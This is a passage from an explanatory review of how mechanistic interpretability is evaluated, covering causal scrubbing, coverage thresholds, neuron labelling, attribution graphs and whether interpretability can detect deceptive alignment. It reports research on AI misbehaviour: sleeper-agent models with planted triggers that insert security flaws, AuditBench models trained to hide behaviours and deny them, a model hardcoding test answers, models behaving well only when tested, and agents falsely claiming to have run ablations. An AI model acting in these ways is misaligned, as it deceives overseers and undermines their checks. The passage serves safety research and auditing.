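Casper still wanted to know why the network made mistakes only near the curved edges while learning the bars so well. A rival explanation later in 2023, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, came closer to an answer. According to it, the network does have a coherent procedure. It uses *x* to choose a pattern for a whole row of the grid, such as "0 on the left, 1 on the right", and then uses *y* to place the change, though imprecisely. Four of its 1,024 MLP neurons, chosen for the purpose,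 reproduced 98.7% of its answers. Attention also mattered more than the first explanation implied. Letting two of the eight attention heads vary, instead of holding them at their averages, raised the match with the network's original answers from 92.9% to 98.9%.

The second account's author was not certain it was right and saw no clear way to check. If it was right and the first account was wrong, then a wrong explanation had passed causal scrubbing. The two may be partly compatible, and the same author later suggested that the network might follow the row procedure but find the cut-off points by interpolation. Casper found the new work compelling too, and remarked that the two projects had produced fairly different accounts of the same process.

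### What passing and failing prove

Solving the first puzzle addressed one of Casper's main complaints, because the researchers explained a network they had not chosen. But it didn't show that their approach was better than the alternatives. One person found the rule by experimenting with the network and using the hint, with no mechanistic analysis, and Casper regretted giving the hint. The work was also slow for such small networks. Each solution took two fairly experienced researchers about 24 working hours, and several other people got stuck. The solvers also knew there was a rule to find, whereas someone auditing a real model wouldn't know whether it had hidden faults.

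The trojan benchmark was easier than real debugging in similar ways. People chose from eight answers, one of which was always correct. Casper and colleagues also warned that networks tend to learn planted associations unusually strongly, so a high score would have been weak evidence that a tool could find natural faults.

They were just as careful about low scores, and wrote that it was unclear how far failure counted against a tool. They had used only 12 trojans and one format of question. Failure is the strongest evidence against a tool when the test is an easier version of the job people claim it can do. By this standard, the saliency methods' struggle to beat an edge detector is quite damaging to the claim that they help with debugging, though they might still be useful for something else. Failing to recover the formula in the second puzzle is weak evidence against the researchers' methods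 if the network never contained that formula.

Casper wanted future tests to use realistic models. A reader replied that toy problems take few resources, are open to more people and help isolate one difficulty at a time, which matters for methods too immature to work on anything larger. Some researchers still use them this way. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, people reverse-engineer small networks trained on tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a list.

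### Comparing methods with the alternatives

Three years later, the interpretability researchers Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) made much the same complaint as Casper. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, they argue that the field needs good criteria for success more than new methods. They propose judging work by whether its insights guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that serve a goal outside interpretability.

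Orgad and colleagues rate interpretability research on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from "could inform safety research" at the bottom to full instructions at the top. *Validation* is how well the researchers have shown that the action works. Much early circuit analysis would score low on both, but Orgad and colleagues still consider such exploratory work essential.

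Their most practical demand is that researchers compare interpretability methods with ordinary techniques, such as writing a better prompt or training the model a little further. They accuse the field of "grading on a curve" by comparing these methods only with one another. They also want interventions to work in other settings and leave unrelated abilities intact. These requirements are not yet standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

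Orgad and colleagues also discuss the opposing view of David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. They accept this and ask only that the field track practical results.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Other work tests whether a method finds explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran.

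The paper's equivalent for AI is BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this with some success. The correlations would probably disappear after a standard statistical correction. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network passes along information about the words it receives.

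The proposed remedy is to run the same method on a copy of the network with random weights, and to count only the part of the original result that exceeds the copy's. For probes, this removed some false findings and made many apparent effects much smaller. This is a minimal test, but some measures fail it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* examines sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. Automated interpretability ratings of these directions were often similar for trained and random transformers. This supports Casper's objection to judging explanations by how easily they come to mind.

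A method can pass this check without narrowing the explanations to one, as happened with Casper's transformer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's criteria guarantee a single explanation for a given behaviour. In toy models small enough to search exhaustively, they found many incompatible explanations, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts. The problem also affects published research. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but that their results couldn't be compared because of the methods they used. Lan and colleagues note that the field still has no widely enforced standards for checking experiments.

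### Shared benchmarks

Researchers now have common tests for comparing methods. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable. Researchers had already studied two of its four tasks heavily, the indirect-object task and arithmetic. The other two, both sets of multiple-choice questions, were chosen because researchers had not studied them, which partly answers Casper's complaint about selected tasks. On the second track, methods trained with labelled examples did best, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary dimensions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, extended the benchmark into an open competition. High scores show that a method locates parts of a computation well, but they do not yet show that it would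 help an engineer.

Researchers have also run the planted-fault test on language models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. With the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. That tool needed no access to the target's internals, and none of the tools that used them performed as well.

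Interpretability tools helped in some cases. On one group of models that opposed AI regulation, adding a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, though two of the prompting tools achieved 15. The results depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour, and on the hardest models no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark with all its faults planted in one way, like the 2023 one, can therefore make a tool look much better or worse than it is.

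Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent did not always guess well when it had good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming competitions, but the agent only asked general questions about code. A more capable agent might make better use of such clues. However, automated research also needs to be checked. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes AI agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they had not.

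## How much of a model the explanations covered

Casper judged explanations by what people could do with them. Redwood Research had tried to measure how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. Some of the field's best-known findings scored poorly on this measure, and by the end of 2023 researchers were arguing over whether explaining even 98% of a network's behaviour would be enough for safety.

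### Measuring an explanation

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. If the model gave that token a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69 nats, and if it gave a 1% chance, the loss is 4.6. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text.

To grade an explanation of one component, such as an attention head, they replace the component with something that does only what the explanation describes. They then compute the share of the loss recovered:

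r = (L_base − L_replaced) / (L_base − L_full)

- L_full is the loss of the untouched model.
- L_base is the loss when the component contributes nothing useful, for instance because researchers have fixed its output at its average.
- L_replaced is the loss with the replacement in place.

The value of r is 100% if the model predicts as well with the replacement as with the real component, and 0% if the replacement does no better than the baseline. It can also be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't strictly a fraction.

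The share of the loss that an explanation recovers depends heavily on the baseline. If a model has a loss of 2 and the replacement raises it to 3, the same explanation recovers 50% of the loss with a baseline of 4 and 80% with a baseline of 7. Researchers can also score an explanation of a whole model this way, using a crude predictor as the baseline, such as one that uses only word frequencies.

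### Causal scrubbing

In December 2022, Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues, including Greenblatt and Shlegeris, published a strict version of this test in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. They complained that researchers tested explanations in ad hoc ways, and wanted a procedure for deriving the test from the explanation. Any explanation implies that certain changes inside the network should make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes as many of those changes as possible at once and checks whether the loss rises.

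One of their examples is a network that receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and a later part checks whether at least one of them passed. The third number is irrelevant. The test on the input (5, 6, 7) goes like this:

1. Start at the output and work backwards through the network.
2. For each part that has a meaning in the explanation, swap in its activation from a random input with the same meaning. Part A can take its activation from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3.
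3. For each part that the explanation treats as irrelevant, swap in its activation from any random input.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and average the loss to get L_replaced.

The team used activations from other inputs instead of zeros or averages because those activations preserve a part's normal range of activity and break only its connection with the right answer. Zeros and averages can put the network in a state it never reaches in ordinary use.

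In a small transformer that decides whether the brackets in a string are balanced, the swaps in a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs. The team tested three claims about how this network worked. One pair of these claims recovered 88% of the performance and another pair recovered 84%, but all three together recovered only 72%. A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, so it usually scores lower, and a vague one can score well because it contains few specific claims. The baseline was also very easy to beat, since it was the loss after shuffling the correct answers. Even at 72%, the scrubbed network had a higher loss than a program that ignores the brackets and always gives the same odds.

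A wrong explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. An explanation may also score too well if it leaves out parts of the network that suppress a mechanism. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add details to an explanation to expose such omissions.

### Induction heads under the test

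In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team tested the standard account of these heads on a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. On passages ending in tokens after which induction is often helpful, the model's loss on the next token was 0.160. The loss rose to 0.213 when the team gave the model's two induction heads activations from unrelated text, which left a difference of 0.053 for an explanation of the heads to recover.

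The team first tested the three parts of the standard account separately. Restricting the query to the current token recovered 51% of the loss, restricting the key to the previous-token head's mark recovered 79%, and restricting the copied information to the token itself recovered 90%. With all three restrictions together, the figure was 35%. The team then revised the account four times:

| Account of the induction heads | Loss recovered | Resulting loss |
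|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% | 0.194 |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% | 0.180 |
| Also lets the heads match on the last three tokens | 76% | 0.173 |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads unrestricted | 91% | 0.165 |
| Instead treats three of those four as looking only at the current token | 86% | 0.167 |

Matching on several tokens helps because a longer match is better evidence that a phrase is repeating. The team preferred the last account to the one that scored 91% because it makes more specific claims. But even this account mostly specifies which information reaches the heads, and relies on the model's own weights for the computation. The team conceded that a person could not fully understand the account.

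Ordinary program code would probably recover much less of the loss. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), the December dialogue between Greenblatt, Nanda and Shlegeris, Nanda asked how much of the loss would be recovered if code performing strict induction replaced the attention heads. Shlegeris estimated 10–20%. Greenblatt thought this was about right given the causal scrubbing results, but expected the answer to vary a lot between models.

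Shlegeris concluded that induction heads do not exist, if the term means heads that are "well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction". Nanda had never believed the heads did only induction. He thought there were many variants of induction, such as matching longer phrases, and valued the discovery because it showed that language models are not incomprehensible inside. The evidence supports both views. The ablations by Olsson and colleagues showed that these heads matter, and Redwood's results showed that the simple description leaves out much of what they do.

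Greenblatt explained why the missing part could matter, using the example of a neuron that fires on French text. A model may have many such neurons, and they can't all be doing the same job. If researchers label each one "French", much of what makes each neuron useful to the model probably lies in the difference between its real activity and what the label predicts.

Nobody had a good way to decide how high an explanation's score needed to be. A few months after publishing causal scrubbing, one of its authors commented on the post that scores such as 20% and 50% were hard to interpret. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. Explanations with the scores the team actually got might be good enough for alignment work or might be useless.

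### The copy-suppression head

Nanda's best example of a well-explained component was an attention head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, counting from zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, a study that Nanda supervised, found that its main job is to stop the model from repeating words. Given "All's fair in love and", the model works roughly as follows:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", because the word has already appeared.
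2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the probability of "love", which leaves more for "war".

This also explained why some heads in earlier studies, including the one on indirect objects, consistently lowered the probability of the right answer. In those artificial sentences the right answer is always a repeated word, so a head that makes repetition less likely looks harmful.

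Most explanations of this kind covered only one narrow task, but this one was meant to hold for all of GPT-2's training text. To test it, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They let it respond only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly as the next token, and only by making those tokens less likely. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. By this measure, copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect.

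Other ways of scoring the same experiment gave different results. The explanation recovered 82% when measured by average loss. But the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, and these effects can cancel out in an average. The figure fell to 45% when the team counted the size of every change regardless of its direction. As a check, the team applied similar restrictions to other heads in the last three layers. Many also scored above 50%, although copy suppression is not their main function, so part of the 77% reflects a lenient test.

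The explanation did worse when the team made it more specific. In the experiment above, the head still used its own attention weights for the tokens it could respond to. The team then recomputed the head's attention to each earlier token using only how strongly the model was predicting that token. This recovered 25%. The figure rose to 61% after the team included closely related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In the dialogue, Nanda put the figure for the more specific account at 30–40%.

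Shlegeris did not accept this as a complete explanation. He thought the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability", and asked why anyone should take 50% as a sign of progress.

### The argument that 99% is needed

Shlegeris's underlying objection was that loss recovered puts too much weight on easy predictions. Most of the improvement over a crude baseline comes from basic knowledge, such as grammar and common phrases, which even small models have. By this measure, GPT-2 small is most of the way from the baseline to GPT-4. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score very well without covering anything that makes it more capable or more dangerous than GPT-2 small.

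Greenblatt turned this into a rough threshold. To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the baseline has a loss of 7 nats, the previous generation of model 2.1, and a new model 2. The new model is 5 nats better than the baseline but only 0.1 better than its predecessor.

| Share of the loss recovered | Resulting loss | Comparison with the older model (2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 3.15 | Much worse |
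| 90% | 2.50 | Worse |
| 98% | 2.10 | Equal |
| 99% | 2.05 | Halfway to the new model |
| 99.9% | 2.005 | Nearly as good as the new model |

A 98% explanation of the new model would predict text no better than the old model does. In general, an explanation beats the old model only if r exceeds 1 − d / (L_base − L_full), where d is the difference in loss between the two models. Greenblatt estimated this threshold at about 98% for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, though he said he should check the numbers, and he suggested 99% as a rough target for large models. He also proposed reporting the result as the amount of training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the explanation.

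The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that a 98% explanation would miss what is new in GPT-4. Two systems with the same loss can have different abilities, so the explanation might capture much of what is new and miss some more ordinary things. Greenblatt accepted this and argued that the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the explanation has captured the new abilities.

The threshold also applies to explanations of whole models. The 77% for copy suppression describes one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, with the rest of the model left intact, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Greenblatt suggested testing a method on a whole model by using it to explain every component of GPT-2 medium and checking whether the result predicts text as well as GPT-2 small does. He said he would be "super impressed" if it did.

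### Nanda's objections

Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 a compelling point and said he would be notably less optimistic if mechanistic interpretability needed 99%. He expected models to consist of many dull rules of thumb that interact in messy ways, which would make such a score unattainable. But he doubted that interpretability needed 99%, and he gave several reasons.

One was his view that most of GPT-4's advantage that matters for safety probably came from a few crucial places where it is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from being slightly better at everything. In the invented example, the new model might be 5 nats better on one token in every 50 and no better on the others, which also gives an average difference of 0.1. An explanation that recovers 98% might fail on exactly those tokens or handle all of them correctly.

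If Nanda is right, the average over ordinary text is a poor test, and a score below 99% does not discredit an explanation. But his argument gives no reason to think that existing explanations cover the crucial places. Researchers would have to test them there to find out. Shlegeris proposed choosing a task that a large model does far better than a small one, and looking for an explanation that covers 80% of the difference. In Greenblatt's example, GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of programming interview problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, so an explanation good enough to solve 40% would be impressive. He thought this was much harder than anything the field had done.

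Nanda's other main objection was that the test itself may damage the model. Replacing a component can put the rest of the network in an unfamiliar state, so some of the lost performance may come from the way the component was replaced rather than from a bad explanation. Shlegeris asked why he should believe this when a wrong explanation was the simpler possibility.

There is good evidence that networks compensate when components are removed or replaced. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), DeepMind researchers reported that when they disabled one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. This could distort r in either direction, because compensating for a missing component lowers L_base and makes the explanation look worse than it is, while compensating for a bad replacement lowers L_replaced and makes it look better. Compensation can't account for the missing 23%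 in the copy-suppression study, because McDougall and colleagues altered only the head's direct effect on the output, leaving the input to later layers unchanged. For other cases, Greenblatt suggested retraining the rest of the model around the explanation so that it could adjust to the change.

Nanda also argued that understanding the gist of an important mechanism might be enough, depending on the purpose. He thought a plan to list all of a model's features and check that none was dangerous would need something like 99.9% coverage. Greenblatt considered whether researchers could explain only the components that matter for safety to a high standard, but doubted they could do this without understanding the others.

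In the comments on the dialogue, the alignment researcher John Wentworth supported the demand for precision for a different reason. He wanted researchers to look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some part of a network's behaviour, because they could then ignore everything else. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the field was already trying to do this, but that researchers didn't reach 99% with a small set, even on pieces of behaviour.

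The participants did not agree. A month later, Shlegeris wrote in a comment on the original post that causal scrubbing's main contribution was negative results, which had led his team to abandon interpretability. He believed that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and he wished his team had never tried. Like Casper, he now wanted researchers who use a model's internals to judge their methods by performance on practical tasks. Another commenter pointed out that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on many small models, and that the explanation of modular addition had held up.

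### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

DeepMind had already studied a task of the kind Shlegeris proposed, one that only a large model could do. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), including Nanda and Shah, examined the language model Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. It gave the correct letter for 68% of a standard set of multiple-choice questions, while a version with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, close to guessing.

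The team studied how Chinchilla selects the letter that matches the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. They measured how much each of the model's roughly 5,200 attention heads and MLPs directly raised the score of the correct letter, and picked out 45 of them. They then ran the model on one question while replacing the activations of these 45 components with their activations from another question. The model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the other question, so the components carried most of the relevant information.

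The most interesting of them were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. The team suspected that these heads select the answer by its position in a list, such as "the third item". It reduced the matching of queries and keys in each head to three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions. To test whether those dimensions represented position, the team relabelled the answers with random capitals, such as O, E, B and P in place of A, B, C and D. On the relabelled questions, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. They seemed to represent partly the position in the list and partly the specific letters A to D.

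The study showed that existing tools could find important components in a model of this size without major changes to the tools, but the account of what those components compute failed to generalise even to a different set of letters. In the dialogue, Shlegeris insisted on the distinction between finding a circuit and explaining it, and Nanda agreed that a small set of components is not an explanation until researchers know what each one does.

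Lieberum and colleagues also limited the task to six topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well, and did not try to explain how it knows the answers. They suspected the smaller model failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because naming the letter is inherently hard. They called their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory", and said the work was so labour-intensive that future research should focus more on automation.

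### Using GPT-4 to label neurons

OpenAI had tried automation two months earlier. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. They did this in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to, such as references to films and entertainment.
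2. Given only this description, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activations on text.
3. A program scores the description by how well the predicted activations match the real ones. A perfect match scores 1.

About 1,000 neurons, roughly 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions raised the scores, as did using a more capable model to write them. People still wrote better descriptions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, the method also did worse on larger models, perhaps because neurons in later layers are harder to explain.

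These scores measure how well a description predicts when a neuron is active, not how the neuron affects the model's output, so they are not comparable with loss recovered. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether a neuron was active on all inputs that mention the concept in its description and on no others, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the expected kind.

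The experiment did show that labour need not limit the number of descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the approach from neurons to sparse autoencoder features and generated descriptions for millions of them. Making the descriptions accurate remained harder than producing many of them.

### What attribution graphs cover

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which are meant to trace whole computations. Each graph shows how the features active on a particular prompt influence one another and the model's answer. To build one, researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using features that people can more easily interpret. They then substitute it for the MLPs and trace the connections between features in the resulting "replacement model."

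The replacement model tests coverage directly because it runs on the features alone. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the research, reports that with the largest transcoder, its most likely token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. Another measure is the share of influence from prompt to answer that passes entirely through features, with stronger paths counting for more. *Cross layer transcoders attribution graphs circuit tracing* puts this share at 61%, compared with 37% for an older type of transcoder that handles each layer separately. Neither figure is a share of the loss, so neither can be compared directly with Greenblatt's threshold. But a replacement whose most likely token differs from the original's half the time is surely far from capturing the difference between two generations of models.

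For an individual graph, researchers normally use a version that reproduces the original MLP outputs exactly by adding back whatever the transcoder got wrong (Goodfire, *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*). This guarantees the match but leaves the corrections, which are part of the computation, unexplained. The original graphs also took the attention patterns as given, so they could not show why a head attended to one word and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover this.

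An explanation that covers more of a model may not be more accurate. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy network whose workings were known. The network computed its answer in several steps, but the transcoder reproduced the correct outputs with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The usual training penalty for activating too many features at once can encourage this. The study also found preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, since the two types of transcoder sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

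## Whether interpretability could find or rule out deception

An explanation that leaves out part of a model may leave out the part that makes it deceptive, so the argument about coverage mattered most for deceptive alignment. In the December 2023 dialogue, Greenblatt thought that showing a model is deceptive could be much easier than showing that it isn't. He doubted that mechanistic interpretability would ever give strong evidence that a model was not deceptive, even if the research went well.

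### Why finding nothing proves little

One clear example is enough to show that a model is deceptive. Greenblatt's example was an input that leads the model to try to take over. Researchers who understood the model's internals might be able to construct such an input, and others could confirm the result by running the model, even if they didn't trust the method used to construct it. He added that mechanistic interpretability would have to compete here with other techniques that use a model's internals.

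To show that a model isn't deceptive, researchers have to rule out deception everywhere it could be in the model. If they explain only some components, the rest might contain the scheming. If they explain all of them, they will have something like a huge program whose individual steps a person can understand, but Greenblatt thought those steps could still combine into scheming in ways nobody foresaw. Only a very clean internal organisation would remove this worry, and he considered that very unlikely.

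He therefore doubted that evidence from mechanistic interpretability would ever shift his odds against deceptive alignment by more than a factor of ten. The factor is a likelihood ratio:

R = P(search finds nothing | model is honest) / P(search finds nothing | model is deceptive)

After a search that finds nothing, the odds that the model is deceptive are the earlier odds divided by R. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, and R is 10:

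1. A 20% chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.
2. Dividing by 10 gives odds of 0.025.
3. Odds of 0.025 correspond to a probability of 0.025 / 1.025, or about 2.4%.

The search has removed most of the risk, but a developer who releases the model still faces about a 1 in 41 chance that it is deceptive. Reducing the risk from 20% to 0.1% would take an R of about 250. The numerator of R can't exceed 1, so R can't exceed 1 divided by the share of deceptive models that the search misses. An R of 10 therefore requires a search that misses at most 10% of deceptive models, and an R of 250 requires one that misses at most 0.4%.

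The same arithmetic shows why a weak tool can still be useful for finding deception. If a tool flags only 10% of deceptive models and 0.1% of honest ones, a flag raises the probability of deception from 20% to 96%. If the tool finds nothing, the probability falls only to 18%. This fits Nanda's 2022 suggestion that inspecting random pieces of a model might be enough to catch deception. But the result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the tool flagged 5% of honest models, a flag would raise the probability to only 33%.

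Greenblatt's factor of ten expresses his judgement that at least a tenth of deceptive models would get through even a good search. Nobody had data from which to derive the figure.

### The objections to listing every feature

The most ambitious plan for ruling out deception was enumerative safety, the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. Segerie called it "doomed from the start" in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

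His main objection was that a feature isn't dangerous in itself. An image model with a feature that resembles a gun may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise guns. Similarly, a model needs some representation of lying to summarise a detective novel or warn a user about a scam, so finding that representation does not show that the model lies.

Segerie also argued that the dangerous properties of models are broad abilities, such as hacking or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances). He expected situational awareness to consist of ordinary features for things like the date, the model's location and what its users need. Each is harmless on its own, and removing them would make the model less useful.

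According to an argument Segerie cited, a system can be deceptive even if none of its parts is, because of how those parts interact with each other and their surroundings. Some of what determines a model's behaviour may be outside the network. For example, a model that looks up recipes in a book and follows them will behave differently with a different book, and a list of the model's features wouldn't include the recipes.

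These are good objections to a plan that judges features by their labels, but they are weaker against one that traces what each feature does, since a gun feature that only helps to caption photographs has different connections from one that helps to plan a purchase. But tracing those connections is reverse engineering, and enumerative safety was attractive partly because a list seemed easier to check than a whole mechanism. Segerie pointed out that researchers had already labeled the neurons of vision models automatically, and that this had not changed how people make those models safer.

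Another objection would apply even if researchers had a perfect list. Segerie quoted Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who helped introduce the idea of deceptive alignment, on why a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for a jungle, but it might still seize power given the chance. It could behave well simply because it has concluded that pleasing an overseer is generally a good way to gain influence.

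Hubinger's point counts most against methods that read a model's activations, because the activations an inspector sees may show no sign of deception. The model's weights must still contain whatever would make it act differently given the opportunity. Someone who fully understood the weights could in principle find this, but nobody had come close to understanding a large model that well.

In the dialogue, Nanda was also fairly pessimistic about enumerative safety. One participant replied that the method probably doesn't start to work at any single level of coverage, and that researchers should ask how the likelihood ratio grows as they explain more features. This is a better question than whether enumeration succeeds or fails, but the reply does not answer Hubinger's objection, which would limit the ratio even at full coverage.

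### Hubinger's eight levels

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) described what the research would need to achieve. It distinguished best-case transparency, which means understanding a chosen piece of a model, such as what one attention head does, from worst-case transparency, which means establishing whether something exists anywhere in the model. Whether any part of a model is deceptive is a worst-case question. Researchers can't settle it by behavioural testing alone, because the model might misbehave only in situations they can't simulate.

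He combined this distinction with two others: whether the tools still work when developers train a model against their output, and whether they work on a model that is trying to evade them.

| Level | What researchers would be able to do | Reliable for deceptive models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the important parts of a trained model | No |
| 2 | Understand how and why those parts formed during training | No |
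| 3 | Train a chosen part to have a property and still trust the tools | No |
| 4 | Check whether a property exists anywhere in a model | No |
| 5 | Understand how training produced such a property | No |
| 6 | Reliably train a whole model to have or lack a property | No |
| 7 | Detect deception, including while it develops in training | Yes |
| 8 | Train the deception away | Yes |

Levels 3, 6 and 8 are separate steps because training a model against an internal signal may hide what the signal measures without removing it.

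Hubinger reported some progress on level 2, including the study of how induction heads form. He called progress on level 3 "essentially nonexistent" and knew of little work on level 4. In August 2023, Segerie put the field at level 2 and said it had already run into negative results at level 4. He argued that only levels 7 and 8 offered any way to deal with deception, and concluded that auditing for deception was out of reach.

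Segerie's reading was a little stricter than Hubinger's own. Hubinger thought solving alignment would come within reach at level 6, because developers could use it to prevent deception from arising. They would look for something a model needs to become deceptive, such as planning far ahead, and train it away while the model was still honest. This would fail if a model could become deceptive without the supposed precondition. Levels 4 and 5 have a worse problem, because those tools are reliable only on honest models, and an auditor with nothing better can't tell whether a model is honest.

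Both critics and supporters could cite the ladder in their favor. Hubinger expected robustness to deceptive models to be extremely difficult to achieve, but he also thought that researchers could develop powerful transparency tools, and that these tools were the hardest thing to replace in any plan for safe AI. He recommended auditing games, in which auditors look for a planted problem, because they force people to ask worst-case questions.

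### What incomplete evidence is good for

One reply was that interpretability could be useful even if it could not rule out deception in any model. A participant in the dialogue imagined asking a model an innocent question that had some bearing on escape, and seeing neurons associated with murder and deception become active. This method would miss most deception, but such activity would be a warning sign. Another participant thought simpler approaches, such as asking the model questions, were reasonably likely to produce the same evidence with less work. Researchers who wanted an internal signal could train a probe to detect deception directly, without first breaking the model into features.

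A supporter of sparse autoencoders would have trusted a deception feature somewhat more than a probe, but would have expected it to be harder to find. Deception would probably split into many subtle features, with no clear boundary between them and the model's ordinary understanding of other people. If so, an inspector would face a milder version of Segerie's gun problem with each feature.

Researchers can also use a model's internal signals to improve behavioural tests. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, which makes a good result hard to interpret. If researchers find a direction in the activations that represents "this is a test", they can steer the model by adding or subtracting that direction while it runs, and see whether its behaviour changes. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited Anthropic's work of this kind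 on Claude Sonnet, in which simple steering was more effective than complicated methods. Steering does not require a complete account of the model, and the final judgement is still based on behaviour that anyone can examine.

By then Nanda had also changed his mind about probes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called them "a really simple, really boring technique" that works.

### Why planted deception is an uncertain test

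Measuring how often a tool catches deceptive models requires deceptive models to test it on. Researchers could build some, but Greenblatt saw a problem whether or not their methods were restricted. Models built using only simple methods, such as training on examples of scheming, may be much easier to detect than a model that became deceptive naturally. Builders who can use any method could design a model to defeat the tools, including tools that would have caught a natural schemer. The test is therefore either too easy or too hard, by an unknown amount.

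Work on planted triggers soon provided an example. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote ordinary code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. In a follow-up later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to catch such models with probes:

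1. They gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. They took the difference between the model's activations in the two cases as a direction.
3. On new prompts, they measured how far the activations pointed in this direction just before the model responded.

The probe separated the prompts on which the model would misbehave from the others almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, although the researchers built it without examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

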